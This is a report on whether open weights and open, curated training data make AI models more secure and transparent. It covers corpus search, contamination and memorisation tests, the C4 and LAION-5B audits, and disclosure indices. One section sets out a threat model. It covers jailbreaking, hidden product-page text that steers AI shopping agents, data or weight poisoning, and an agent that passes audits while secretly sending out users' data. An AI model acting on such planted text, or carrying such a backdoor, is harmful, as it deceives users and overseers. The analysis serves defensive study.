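# Whether open training data and open foundation models make AI systems more secure and transparent

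## What is meant by open models and curated data, and what is claimed for them

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others let anyone download the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. A few also publish the training code and the corpus (the text, images or other data the model learned from).

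Researchers, companies and governments have argued since at least 2023 over whether publishing models and their training data makes AI systems safer and easier to hold to account. Several developers who publish everything think it does, particularly when the data is carefully selected. Critics reply that nobody can recall published weights, that anyone who has them can remove the safeguards (the trained refusals and filters that limit harmful use), and that published training data proves less than it seems to. Both sides use the word "open" for different kinds of release, and they often cite evidence about one kind in arguments about another.

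### From raw data to released weights

Most of the raw training data for a language model comes from web pages, which programs called crawlers copy automatically. Much of the rest comes from books, program code and scientific papers. Developers curate this data and count what remains in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of Apertus, a Swiss model family from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS, learned from 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages.

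In pretraining, the model predicts each token in the corpus from the ones before it. After every batch, an algorithm compares the predictions with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) puts the computing requirement at thousands of graphics processors running for weeks or months. The resulting "base model" can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions and has little tendency to refuse them. Many developers add a late phase, called midtraining, on denser material such as code, mathematics and long documents.

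Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) uses the term for everything developers do to a model after its initial training on the corpus. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on instructions paired with good answers. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better, and have it attempt problems with checkable solutions while an algorithm reinforces whatever led to success. Most of a chatbot's refusals and most of its manner come from post-training.

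A developer can publish the data for one stage of training and withhold the data for another. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), an ETH Zurich review of the security literature, gives the example of the British company Locai Labs. Locai released all the post-training data for its Jupiter model, but built the model on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, whose pretraining corpus is only partly public. Feuer, who works on the fully open Marin models, reports that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public.

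### What curation consists of

Teams differ in what they do to a corpus and in what order. These are the usual steps, each with a small example:

- Choosing sources: a team keeps an online encyclopedia and leaves out a collection of novels still under copyright.
- Honouring opt-outs: a newspaper tells crawlers in 2025 to stay away, and the team also deletes that newspaper's pages from crawls of earlier years. (The Apertus team applies opt-outs retroactively in this way.)
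- Filtering: a classifier throws out a page of repeated advertising phrases or, where the aim is safety, a protocol for growing a dangerous virus.
- Deduplication: three hundred websites carry the same press release, and one copy stays. Repetition makes it likelier that a model will reproduce a text word for word.
- Removing personal data: a script replaces the phone number in a forum post with a placeholder.
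- Decontamination: the team deletes the questions of a mathematics test on which it later means to score the model.
- Rewriting: another model turns a rambling help thread into a clean question and answer.
- Mixing: the team raises program code from 5 to 15 percent of the training tokens.
- Documenting: the team lists every dataset with its version and licence.

A reader therefore learns little from the word "curated" until the purpose of the curation is clear. Xu and colleagues emphasise opt-outs, licences and the removal of personal data, which serve consent and privacy. A corpus could meet all three requirements and still contain the virus protocol.

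### Levels of openness

Zingg and colleagues treat a model's weights, data and "pipeline" as separate things to publish or withhold. The pipeline is the code for data processing, training and evaluation, together with its documentation. A developer could release any combination of the three, but the models in common use are, with few exceptions, closed, open-weight or fully open.

| Level | What the public gets | Examples, as of October 2026 |
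|---|---|---|
| Closed | Access through a service | OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini |
| Open-weight only | Weights | Moonshot AI's Kimi, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek |
| Open weights and code | Weights and pipeline, but no corpus | ALIA (Spain) |
| Open weights and data | Weights and corpus, but no pipeline | Zyphra's Zamba2, SEA-LION v1 (Singapore) |
| Fully open | Weights, pipeline and all or most of the corpus | Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Marin, Apertus |

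The open-weight group changes fastest. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates the release of Kimi K3 to July 2026, and *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported the August release of Muse Glimmer, one of Meta's newer Muse models. An open-weight release may reveal almost nothing about the model's training data. Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters (individual weights), under one of the most permissive licences available, but Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in the accompanying document on the training data.

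There is no sharp line between fully open models and the rest. Zingg and colleagues count Nemotron 3 as fully open, although NVIDIA held back data that it had no right to redistribute. Lambert uses the same models to show that openness is a spectrum. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the data, and the content at those addresses can change or disappear. Developers also often train fully open models on text generated by less open ones, so a reader who traces the training data to its source may find a model whose own data is not public.

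Marin, which began at Stanford and now belongs to the non-profit Open Athena, publishes its work while training is still under way. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a training run for a model with 535 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, whose architecture, data and predicted results anyone can follow online. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) adds that the team publicly predicted the model's score on a standard benchmark months before pretraining was due to end on 1 December, so outsiders can check the prediction against the actual score. Fully open projects have not caught up in capability. Feuer puts Marin's Snowball model nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

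Openness and curation are independent. A developer could train a model on a raw web crawl and publish the crawl, code and weights, which would make the model fully open with little or no curation. Microsoft carefully selected and generated textbook-like material to train its Phi models but kept the corpus private. Evidence that filtering improves a model is therefore not evidence for publishing the filtered data, and publication can have benefits even when the data is unfiltered.

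### The dispute over "open source"

Lambert reserves the name "open source" for models released with their training data and code. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source software licences, adopted a different definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It is based on the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system. Developers must release the weights, the complete training code and "data information", but not necessarily the training data itself. Data information means enough detail about the data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system", including where all the data came from and how the developer selected and filtered it.

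According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, developers must share any training data they legally can and say where others can find or buy data that is public or for sale. They need only give a detailed description of data they cannot share, such as patient records.

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software, objected in the same week. *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (Kühn, 2024) argues that the definition does not require enough disclosure for the public to reproduce a system. Kühn blames this on OSI's decision that a definition no existing system could meet would be pointless, which he thinks gave too much influence to companies that stood to profit from the label. He considers fully public training sets the ideal but does not know whether they are the only acceptable answer,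 and he wanted OSI to publish "recommendations" until somebody knew. Industry opinion also split. BigDATAwire (2024) reported that Luca Antiga, chief technology officer of Lightning AI, wished OSI had required open data, while a supporter of the definition warned that a gold standard no developer would meet "could end up backfiring".

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) defends its position partly on legal grounds. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* cites the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, which went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. Sharing the Pile appears to be lawful in Japan but may not be in the European Union, so if open source status required sharing the training data, Pythia might qualify only in Japan. OSI also argues that training data is not a model's source code, because people who modify a trained model seldom go back to the corpus.

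The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has a fair point about modification, since fine-tuning usually needs only the weights and some code. But someone who wants to know what a model learned from needs to inspect the data itself, because a description of it cannot be searched. OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) lists validation against data poisoning (the planting of harmful material in training data) among the checks that the definition makes possible. That may be true when a developer publishes the data, but it is hard to see how it could be true when the developer only describes it. The gap has mattered little so far for Pythia and OLMo, the best-known models that passed OSI's trial evaluation, because both came with open datasets. However, a hospital's model could pass with its most important data unpublished. Zingg and colleagues reject the looser standard and count data as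 open only if the developer releases all or a large part of it.

### The claim, and the analogy with software

Marin's developers argue most directly for full openness. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, write that public code, data, experiments and training logs let researchers "scrutinize, build upon, and trust" the models. David Siegel, the founder of Open Athena, says that the frontier of AI "shouldn't be built inside a black box". Xu and colleagues say that readers can trace every claim in the Apertus report to released material. The team also publishes the charter of principles that guides the models' behaviour.

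Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that grew out of an online community, give scientific research as their main reason for openness. Ai2 introduced OLMo to accelerate the science of language models, and EleutherAI built Pythia so that researchers could study how models change during training. Two members of EleutherAI and Percy Liang, who later helped to launch Marin, also co-wrote a more guarded account of the benefits. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that public weights let auditors and journalists examine a model more deeply, but do not guarantee openness about what went into it. To find out whether a model amplifies the biases in its training data, for instance, a researcher needs that data.

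Most of these claims concern scrutiny and trust. The further claim, that scrutiny makes a model more secure, relies on an analogy with open-source software. When source code is public, many reviewers can look for flaws, and with enough reviewers, somebody will find each flaw quickly. Programmers call this the "many eyes" principle. Users can also rebuild the program from its code and check, bit by bit, that it matches the copy they run. A developer who expects such checks has good reason not to hide anything. In AI, the corpus and training code correspond to the source code, and the weights to the finished program.

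Zingg and colleagues cite Marin's launch announcement, a 2023 joint statement from Mozilla and a 2024 essay by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as examples of people linking openness to security or trust. Meta was releasing model weights without the training data. In the analogy with open-source software, that is closer to giving away a finished program than to publishing its source code.

Opponents raise two main objections. The first is that developers cannot recall a model or monitor its use once its weights are open, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues themselves list among the distinctive properties of open release, and that fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's refusals. How much harm this adds beyond what closed models and web searches already allow, the "marginal risk", is a separate question. The second objection concerns data and code. Zingg and colleagues argue that a corpus of trillions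 of tokens is too large to inspect thoroughly enough, and that users have no practical way to confirm that a large model's weights came from the published corpus, so they must still trust the developer.

### Transparency, security and four adversaries

In this report, transparency means how much people outside the developer can find out and check about a model's training data, development and behavior. Security means how well the model and the people it affects withstand deliberate attempts to do harm. Improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other. Anyone can search the training data of a fully open model, but a user with the weights may still be able to remove its refusals quickly. A closed model may resist attacks well even though outsiders know almost nothing about why.

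Security also depends on who is attacking, and Zingg and colleagues distinguish four kinds of adversary. The most familiar is a user who misuses a finished model, for example by "jailbreaking" it, which means wording a request so that the model gives instructions it should refuse. They also include in this class a vendor who hides text on a product page so that AI shopping agents buy the more expensive item. An outside poisoner acts earlier, either by posting material where crawlers will collect it or by altering a popular model's weights and offering the copy on a website that imitates the original.

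The remaining two attackers operate from inside the developer. A malicious insider might be an engineer who secretly adds examples to the post-training data so that the model writes insecure code, and who has to get past colleagues' reviews and audits. A malicious developer, where the organisation itself is the attacker, might release an agent that passes every audit but secretly sends users' data back to the organisation.

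Zingg and colleagues argue that publishing source code can help protect software against all four adversaries, but that this does not carry over to language models. The adversaries do call for different remedies. A public corpus gives reviewers a chance, perhaps a slim one, of catching the engineer's additions, but it does nothing to stop a user who has already downloaded the weights.

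## What outsiders can find out from an open corpus

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) puts the training data of OLMo 2 32B, one of Ai2's fully open models, at 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. A person reading 300 tokens a minute, day and night, would need about 29,000 years to finish. Reviewers of an open corpus therefore search it, sample it and run classifiers over it, and they mostly find what they thought to look for.

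### How to search trillions of tokens

The most basic check is whether a given string of words occurs in the corpus, and how often. Scanning the whole corpus for every query would take too long. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there.

Take a corpus of nine words: "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran". Its suffix array looks like this:

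| Row | Starts at word | Text from that word on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the cat ran |
| 2 | 8 | cat ran |
| 3 | 2 | cat saw the dog and the cat ran |
| 4 | 5 | dog and the cat ran |
| 5 | 9 | ran |
| 6 | 3 | saw the dog and the cat ran |
| 7 | 7 | the cat ran |
| 8 | 1 | the cat saw the dog and the cat ran |
| 9 | 4 | the dog and the cat ran |

The computer stores only the starting points and looks up the text when it needs it. To find "the cat", it first checks the middle of the list, at "ran". The phrase comes later in the alphabet, so the computer skips the first five rows, checks the middle of the rest, and repeats this until it finds the phrase. Alphabetical order puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another. Here they are in rows 7 and 8, so the phrase occurs twice, starting at words 7 and 1. Each look halves the number of rows left to search, so a list of a trillion entries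 needs only about 40 looks.

Infini-gram uses two bytes for each token and five for its place in the sorted list. The index for RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes up about 10 terabytes of disk. A single machine built it in two days, and counting a phrase takes under 20 milliseconds on average. The team indexed four public corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens and put a public search page online.

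Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later switched to a compressed index, described in *Infini-gram mini*, that is less than half the size of the text. Searches are slower (counting a string of a thousand characters can take 25 seconds), but one machine could index 46 terabytes of text in 50 days. These storage and computing needs are low enough for a university group to search almost any corpus that a developer publishes.

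### Tracing an answer to its training text

OLMoTrace, a tool on Ai2's public demonstration site, uses the same kind of index to match a model's output against its training data. Suppose a model trained on the nine-word corpus writes "the cat sat". The tool looks up the whole phrase, which would belong between rows 7 and 8. Both rows begin with "the cat", so that is the longest match from the first word. The longest match from the second word is "cat", which the tool drops because the longer match already contains it. The word "sat" has no match. The tool needs only one lookup per starting point and can run all the lookups at once.

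A real answer produces many matches, most of them uninteresting. The tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest product, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. It keeps one match for every twenty tokens of the answer, or about 23 for an answer of typical length. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match, merges overlaps, and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. Searching and fetching take about 4.5 seconds.

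In one of the team's examples, OLMo correctly solved a combinatorics problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found one line of the calculation word for word in the post-training data. The match is a useful hint, but the line only calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which many textbooks also do. The documents OLMoTrace retrieves vary in relevance. Before some later tuning, a human expert rated their relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the top-ranked document an average of 1.90 and the top five an average of 1.43.

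Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat a match in OLMoTrace as the cause of an output or as evidence for it. The absence of a match is even harder to interpret, because the tool finds only identical wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code with renamed variables and functions, and each new name split a match in two. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Paraphrasing would presumably break matches in ordinary prose too.

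Any developer could build such a tool for its own corpus, but outsiders could check the results only if the corpus were public.

### Checking a benchmark for leaked questions

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. If the questions and answers were in the training data, a model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. Reviewers call this contamination, and they can check for it directly in an open corpus by searching for the test material.

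Xu, Liu and colleagues cut each test question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new string at every word, and search the corpus for each one. The contamination score is the share of strings that occur at least once:

η = strings found in the corpus / strings checked

They label a question clean below 20 percent, suspicious from 20 to 80 percent, and dirty from 80 percent upwards.

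For example, a question of 40 words with five letters each has 239 characters including spaces, so a 50-character string can start at any of the first 32 words. If a web page in the corpus reproduces the question exactly, all 32 strings occur and η is 100 percent. If the page has a different ninth word, nine strings no longer match, because each string covers eight words and the first letters of the next. That leaves 23 of 32, or 72 percent, and the question is classed as suspicious instead of dirty. If the 18th and 27th words also differ, only 5 of the 32 strings match. η is then 16 percent and the question counts as clean, although 37 of its 40 words are on the page and any person would recognise it.

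The method therefore misses lightly edited copies, but it still finds many others. Xu, Liu and colleagues checked 24 benchmarks. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus of 17 terabytes, they found that 27.7 percent of sampled questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, were dirty, as were 40.1 percent of passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Of the dirty entries in that corpus, 82.6 percent had the correct answer next to the question in the benchmark's format, and about 1 percent were false alarms.

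Questions from newer benchmarks are absent from older training data but turn up in later web crawls. None of the 30 questions from AIME 2024 was in DCLM-baseline, whose text ends in 2022, but three were in a web crawl from January 2025. These figures measure how much of a benchmark a model could have seen, not how many points it gained as a result. Measuring the gain would take a comparison of the model's scores on contaminated and uncontaminated questions, or a second training run.

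Developers rarely publish a full check for overlap between training data and tests. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documentation of 41 model releases, 14 of which came with code and either the data or enough information to reproduce it. None met the criterion for reporting overlap, partly because it requires more than a few selected benchmarks. When the corpus is public, outsiders can measure the overlap themselves.

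### Measuring memorisation

A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce it word for word. The usual test is to give the model the beginning of a training document and compare its continuation with the real one, which requires having the document. A researcher who also has the order of the training data and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training) can compare the model just before and just after it trained on a passage, and check whether it can still reproduce the passage a hundred billion tokens later. Pythia and OLMo come with both data and checkpoints. An open-weight model without a corpus allows only a much cruder version of the memorisation test.

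Liu, Min and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2 models the first 50 tokens of documents from a held-out part of the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, and had them continue the text. The researchers measured how long a stretch of each continuation also appeared in the rest of the Pile, and how often the model's next token matched the one predicted from the Pile. Both measures were slightly higher for larger models. The researchers concluded that larger models memorise more and are more likely to copy.

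The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. Meta did not publish Llama 2's corpus, so the test used the Pile instead, and a larger model may just be better at producing phrases that many people write. Running the test on Pythia's checkpoints would address both problems, because Pythia was trained on the Pile and a reviewer could compare the same model before and after it trained on a passage.

### The C4 audit, and what a filter removes

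Google researchers filtered a web crawl from April 2019 to make C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, and trained their T5 models on it. They published the scripts, which cost thousands of dollars to run, but not the corpus itself. Dodge, Sap and colleagues put a copy online and audited it in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). The corpus contained 156 billion tokens from 365 million documents.

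Some of the findings came from simple counting. Google's patent search contributed more text than any other website, and many of its documents were machine-translated from other languages. Servers in the United States hosted about half of a sample of 175,000 pages. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations, hosted only 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States.

The audit is best known for examining text that Google's filter had removed from the corpus. The filter deleted every page containing any word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without that step, which brought back about 30 million documents. They then sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers also read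 a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

Next they ran a classifier that assigns a text to the variety of English it most resembles. The word filter had removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2 percent in white-aligned English, a nearly sevenfold difference between the highest and lowest rates. The classifier was trained on 60 million tweets and may label web pages less accurately. Some words on the blocklist may also make it more likely to choose one dialect label, which would exaggerate the gap.

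The auditors needed both the unfiltered crawl and the exact filtering rules to attribute part of the shortage of African American English to the filter. Only 0.07 percent of documents in the finished corpus are in African American English, but that could simply reflect what is on the web. If a developer publishes a carefully curated corpus but keeps the discarded material private, outsiders cannot check the curation.

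Dodge and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, a descendant of T5, with 294,000 multiple-choice questions about which of two people from different ethnic groups had done something good or bad. The model's answers favoured "Jewish" over "Arab". In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent near "Arab". The corpus and the model were biased in the same direction, but the researchers point out that they did not show that one caused the other.

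### LAION-5B

In 2022 the non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion web links to images, with captions. Parts of it were used to train Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory began with entries that LAION's own software had scored as probably unsafe. They sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally view such material, verified matches where it could. The team used the confirmed cases to find more candidates, and also compared fingerprints in the dataset with a list held by a US clearing house. According to the observatory's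 *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never looked at the images.

Researchers examined more than 32 million entries in a LAION image dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that they found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset.

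Supporters of open data can fairly claim this as a success. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel says the analysis was possible only because the developers had been open about their training material. He suspects other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, and thinks outsiders should be able to audit their data too. Because the data was open, Human Rights Watch was later able to report 399 links that might expose private information about children.

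However, outsiders were slow to investigate the child abuse images in LAION's dataset. LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such images in their public chat as early as 2021, according to 404 Media, and Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been flagging some of them in online forums since April 2023. Stanford began work in September, after someone who had failed to get any action elsewhere asked for help. Part of the reason for the delay is that the law forbids people to look for such images, so hardly anybody could check the links, although anybody could download them. The audit depended on a few institutions with special access. LAION could have gone to the same institutions before release, as a closed developer also could, and Thiel says this would have let it filter out every known image while assembling the dataset.

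By the time of the report, people had already copied the data and trained models on it. The Stanford team asked anyone with a training set built from LAION-5B to delete it or get help cleaning it, and asked platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion (Fortune, 2023). Thiel told Hendrix that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and that most of the harm came from the models rather than the list of links. Runway, which had worked on that version, removed it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face about eight months later (PetaPixel, *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM*, 2024), but copies remained on people's own computers.

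Cleaning the dataset was also difficult. Its repository keeps a public history of changes, so deleting only the offending links would have given readers a list of them. LAION (2024) therefore deleted them together with tens of millions of other entries to make a new version, Re-LAION-5B. It compared the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 offending links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. About 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions remain. Anyone with an old copy can clean it by deleting the entries that are missing from the new version.

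LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands. The number is an upper bound only for images that the partner organisations already knew about. LAION also matched exact fingerprints, which change completely if someone resizes or recompresses an image. Thiel said his gut feeling was that the true number might be two to five times what his team had found.

LAION also complains that it learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication. Security researchers normally warn a software maker first, so that it can fix a flaw before others exploit it, and LAION argues that dataset makers should get the same warning. That seems right for the dataset, although an earlier warning would not have fixed models that people had already downloaded.

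### When the data is a list of links

About 30 percent of the links that Thiel's team checked were dead, so the team could not examine images that Stable Diffusion may have learned from while they were still online. Text corpora have the same weakness. Zingg and colleagues mention the books section of RedPajama, which is no longer available, and a collection of Finnish news whose licence changed after release.

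An attacker can also take over an expired address and put a different file there. Publishing a fingerprint of each file helps with this. LAION computed fingerprints for the images in early 2023, so people who download the dataset now can reject any file that has changed, although they cannot use the fingerprints to recover a missing one.

### From "it was in the data" to "it caused the behaviour"

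To tell whether a suspicious document in the corpus caused a suspicious behavior in the model, a reviewer needs to know how the model would behave if the developer had left the document out. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without it, but doing that for every document is infeasible.

Influence functions estimate the answer from the finished model. They use the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which small changes to the weights alter the prediction error fastest. For a training document z and a model's answer q, the estimate is:

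influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are the gradients for the document and the answer, and H describes how the loss curves around the final weights. The score is high when learning the document would move the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely. H is too big to compute exactly for a large model, so every practical method approximates it. The derivation also assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models.

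Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions could pick out the training sentences that carried a particular fact or point of grammar. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with those sentences and once without. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but results varied a lot. For one grammatical construction, up to 86 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences contained it. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the highest figure was 30 percent, compared with 100 percent for a plain keyword search.

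Facts were harder to trace to the training text. The team tested 3,221 facts whose two names, such as Paris and France, appeared together at least ten times in Wikipedia. The model trained on the full text got 20.5 percent of them right. Retraining without the sentences that named both, and without many that named only one, lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. The retrained model missed 261 facts that the first had got right, but it also got some right that the first had missed, partly because deleting names had removed plausible wrong answers. So even a sentence that states a fact is often not the reason a model gets it right.

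For the facts that did depend on the deleted sentences, only 19 percent of the ten most influential sentences contained both names, and 66 percent contained just one. The sentences with one name are not necessarily all mistakes, since a model may learn partly from how common a name is. But a reviewer who asked why the model gives Paris as the capital of France would mostly get sentences that mention only one of the two. The models were very small by current standards, and the team trained each one only once, although influence scores can change from one training run to the next.

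Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found one reason attribution fails and a partial remedy. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact. A standard method called TRAK recovered about 90 percent of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10 percent when each had fifty differently worded documents. This matters because real corpora repeat most facts many times.

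Only a few words in a document carry the fact, but standard methods average over all of them. The usual loss makes this worse because it multiplies the gradient for each token by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Once a model has learned a fact well and p reaches 0.99, the most informative token keeps only a hundredth of its weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues removed that factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. Keyword search already did well on the same task because the invented names were so distinctive. The experiments also used fine-tuning on a small set of documents, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain in a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens.

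Attribution scores can also be poor predictors of what happens when someone removes the high-scoring examples or changes their weight in training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which the scores corresponded only weakly to those effects. The dependable test is still to retrain without the suspect text. An open corpus and open code make that possible in principle, but few outsiders could pay to retrain a model the size of OLMo 2 32B.

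## How much developers disclose, and why they withhold data

Outsiders can search a corpus only if its developer publishes it, and most developers don't describe theirs in detail. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have tracked disclosure since 2023 with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 on what they tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), still the latest edition in early December 2026, scored thirteen companies.

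### How the index works

The team asks 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model and gives one point for every yes. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use. A company earns the point for data size by stating how much data it used. To earn the point for replicability, it has to describe the data well enough for an outsider to rebuild the dataset. Because all points count equally, a company gains as much from disclosing an organisation chart as from disclosing a breakdown of the corpus by language.

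Seven of the companies filled in their own reports. The team compiled the other six from public documents, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two researchers scored each of the 1,300 answers separately and agreed on 89.4 percent of them. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The index covers only companies, so it omits Ai2, EleutherAI, Marin and the Apertus team, and compares closed models with open-weight ones.

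### Open weights and transparency

The scores below are for flagship models as of May 2025. "Data sources" covers the twelve questions about how the company acquired its data, and "data properties" covers the five about the corpus's size, languages, subject matter, accessibility and replicability.

| Company | Flagship weights | Total (of 100) | Data sources (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
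| IBM | Open | 95 | 12 | 5 |
| Writer | Closed | 72 | 7 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | 11 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| Google | Closed | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Amazon | Closed | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral | Closed | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Closed | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Closed | 14 | 0 | 0 |

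The five open-weight developers averaged 50 points and the eight closed ones 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81, account for the whole difference. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models were far more influential, averaged 30, the same as the closed developers other than Writer. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) warns against assuming that a company that releases weights will be open about anything else.

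The three big open-weight developers disclosed slightly more about their training data than their closed rivals did, mainly because each stated the size of its corpus. None of them said what mix of subjects or languages it contained. IBM was the only company to describe its data well enough for others to replicate it, and the only one to give outsiders such as auditors direct access. Its example shows that a developer can let outsiders examine a corpus without publishing it.

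The average across all thirteen companies was 41, down from 58 the year before. I would not read the whole drop as growing secrecy.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced 55 of its 100 questions, made others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. It also added four companies, all of which scored low; without them, the 2025 average is 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, against 25 for the rest.

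Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs published its computing and energy use in 2024 but stopped in 2025, and Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report.

More recent reviews also find little disclosure about data. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions based on the EU's AI Act. The fully open Apertus 70B came first with 38 of 42 points, and the average was 26.9. But the smaller Apertus 8B scored 32, one point more than eight open-weight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, so a developer can evidently do quite well on a documentation test without publishing its training data.

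### Disclosure by fully open models

The index excludes universities and non-profits. Islam and Zaman fill that gap with an audit of 41 model releases, using the 24 index criteria that concern pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, while the 14 releases with public code and public or reproducible data averaged 16.07. No open-weight release met more than 10 criteria, and every release in the other group met at least 14.

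Part of this gap is circular, because Islam and Zaman sorted the models by whether outsiders could get the training code and data, and some of the 24 criteria cover the same things. All 14 of the more open releases met the criteria for training code and replicable data and none of the open-weight ones did, so those two criteria account for two points of a gap of almost eleven. Anyone who publishes a corpus can also easily meet several others, such as naming the public datasets used. The comparison therefore describes what comes with a fully open release, and is not evidence that openness makes a developer more forthcoming about other matters.

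The highest-scoring release met 18 of the 24 criteria. None of the 14 more open releases met the criterion for language composition, and only three met the one for subject matter. A researcher could work out both from a public corpus, but the developers had not done so to the required standard. None of the 41 releases got credit for giving third parties access to the data, even though anyone can download the corpora of Pythia and OLMo. Scores evidently depend on whether developers make a particular kind of statement, as well as on how open they are.

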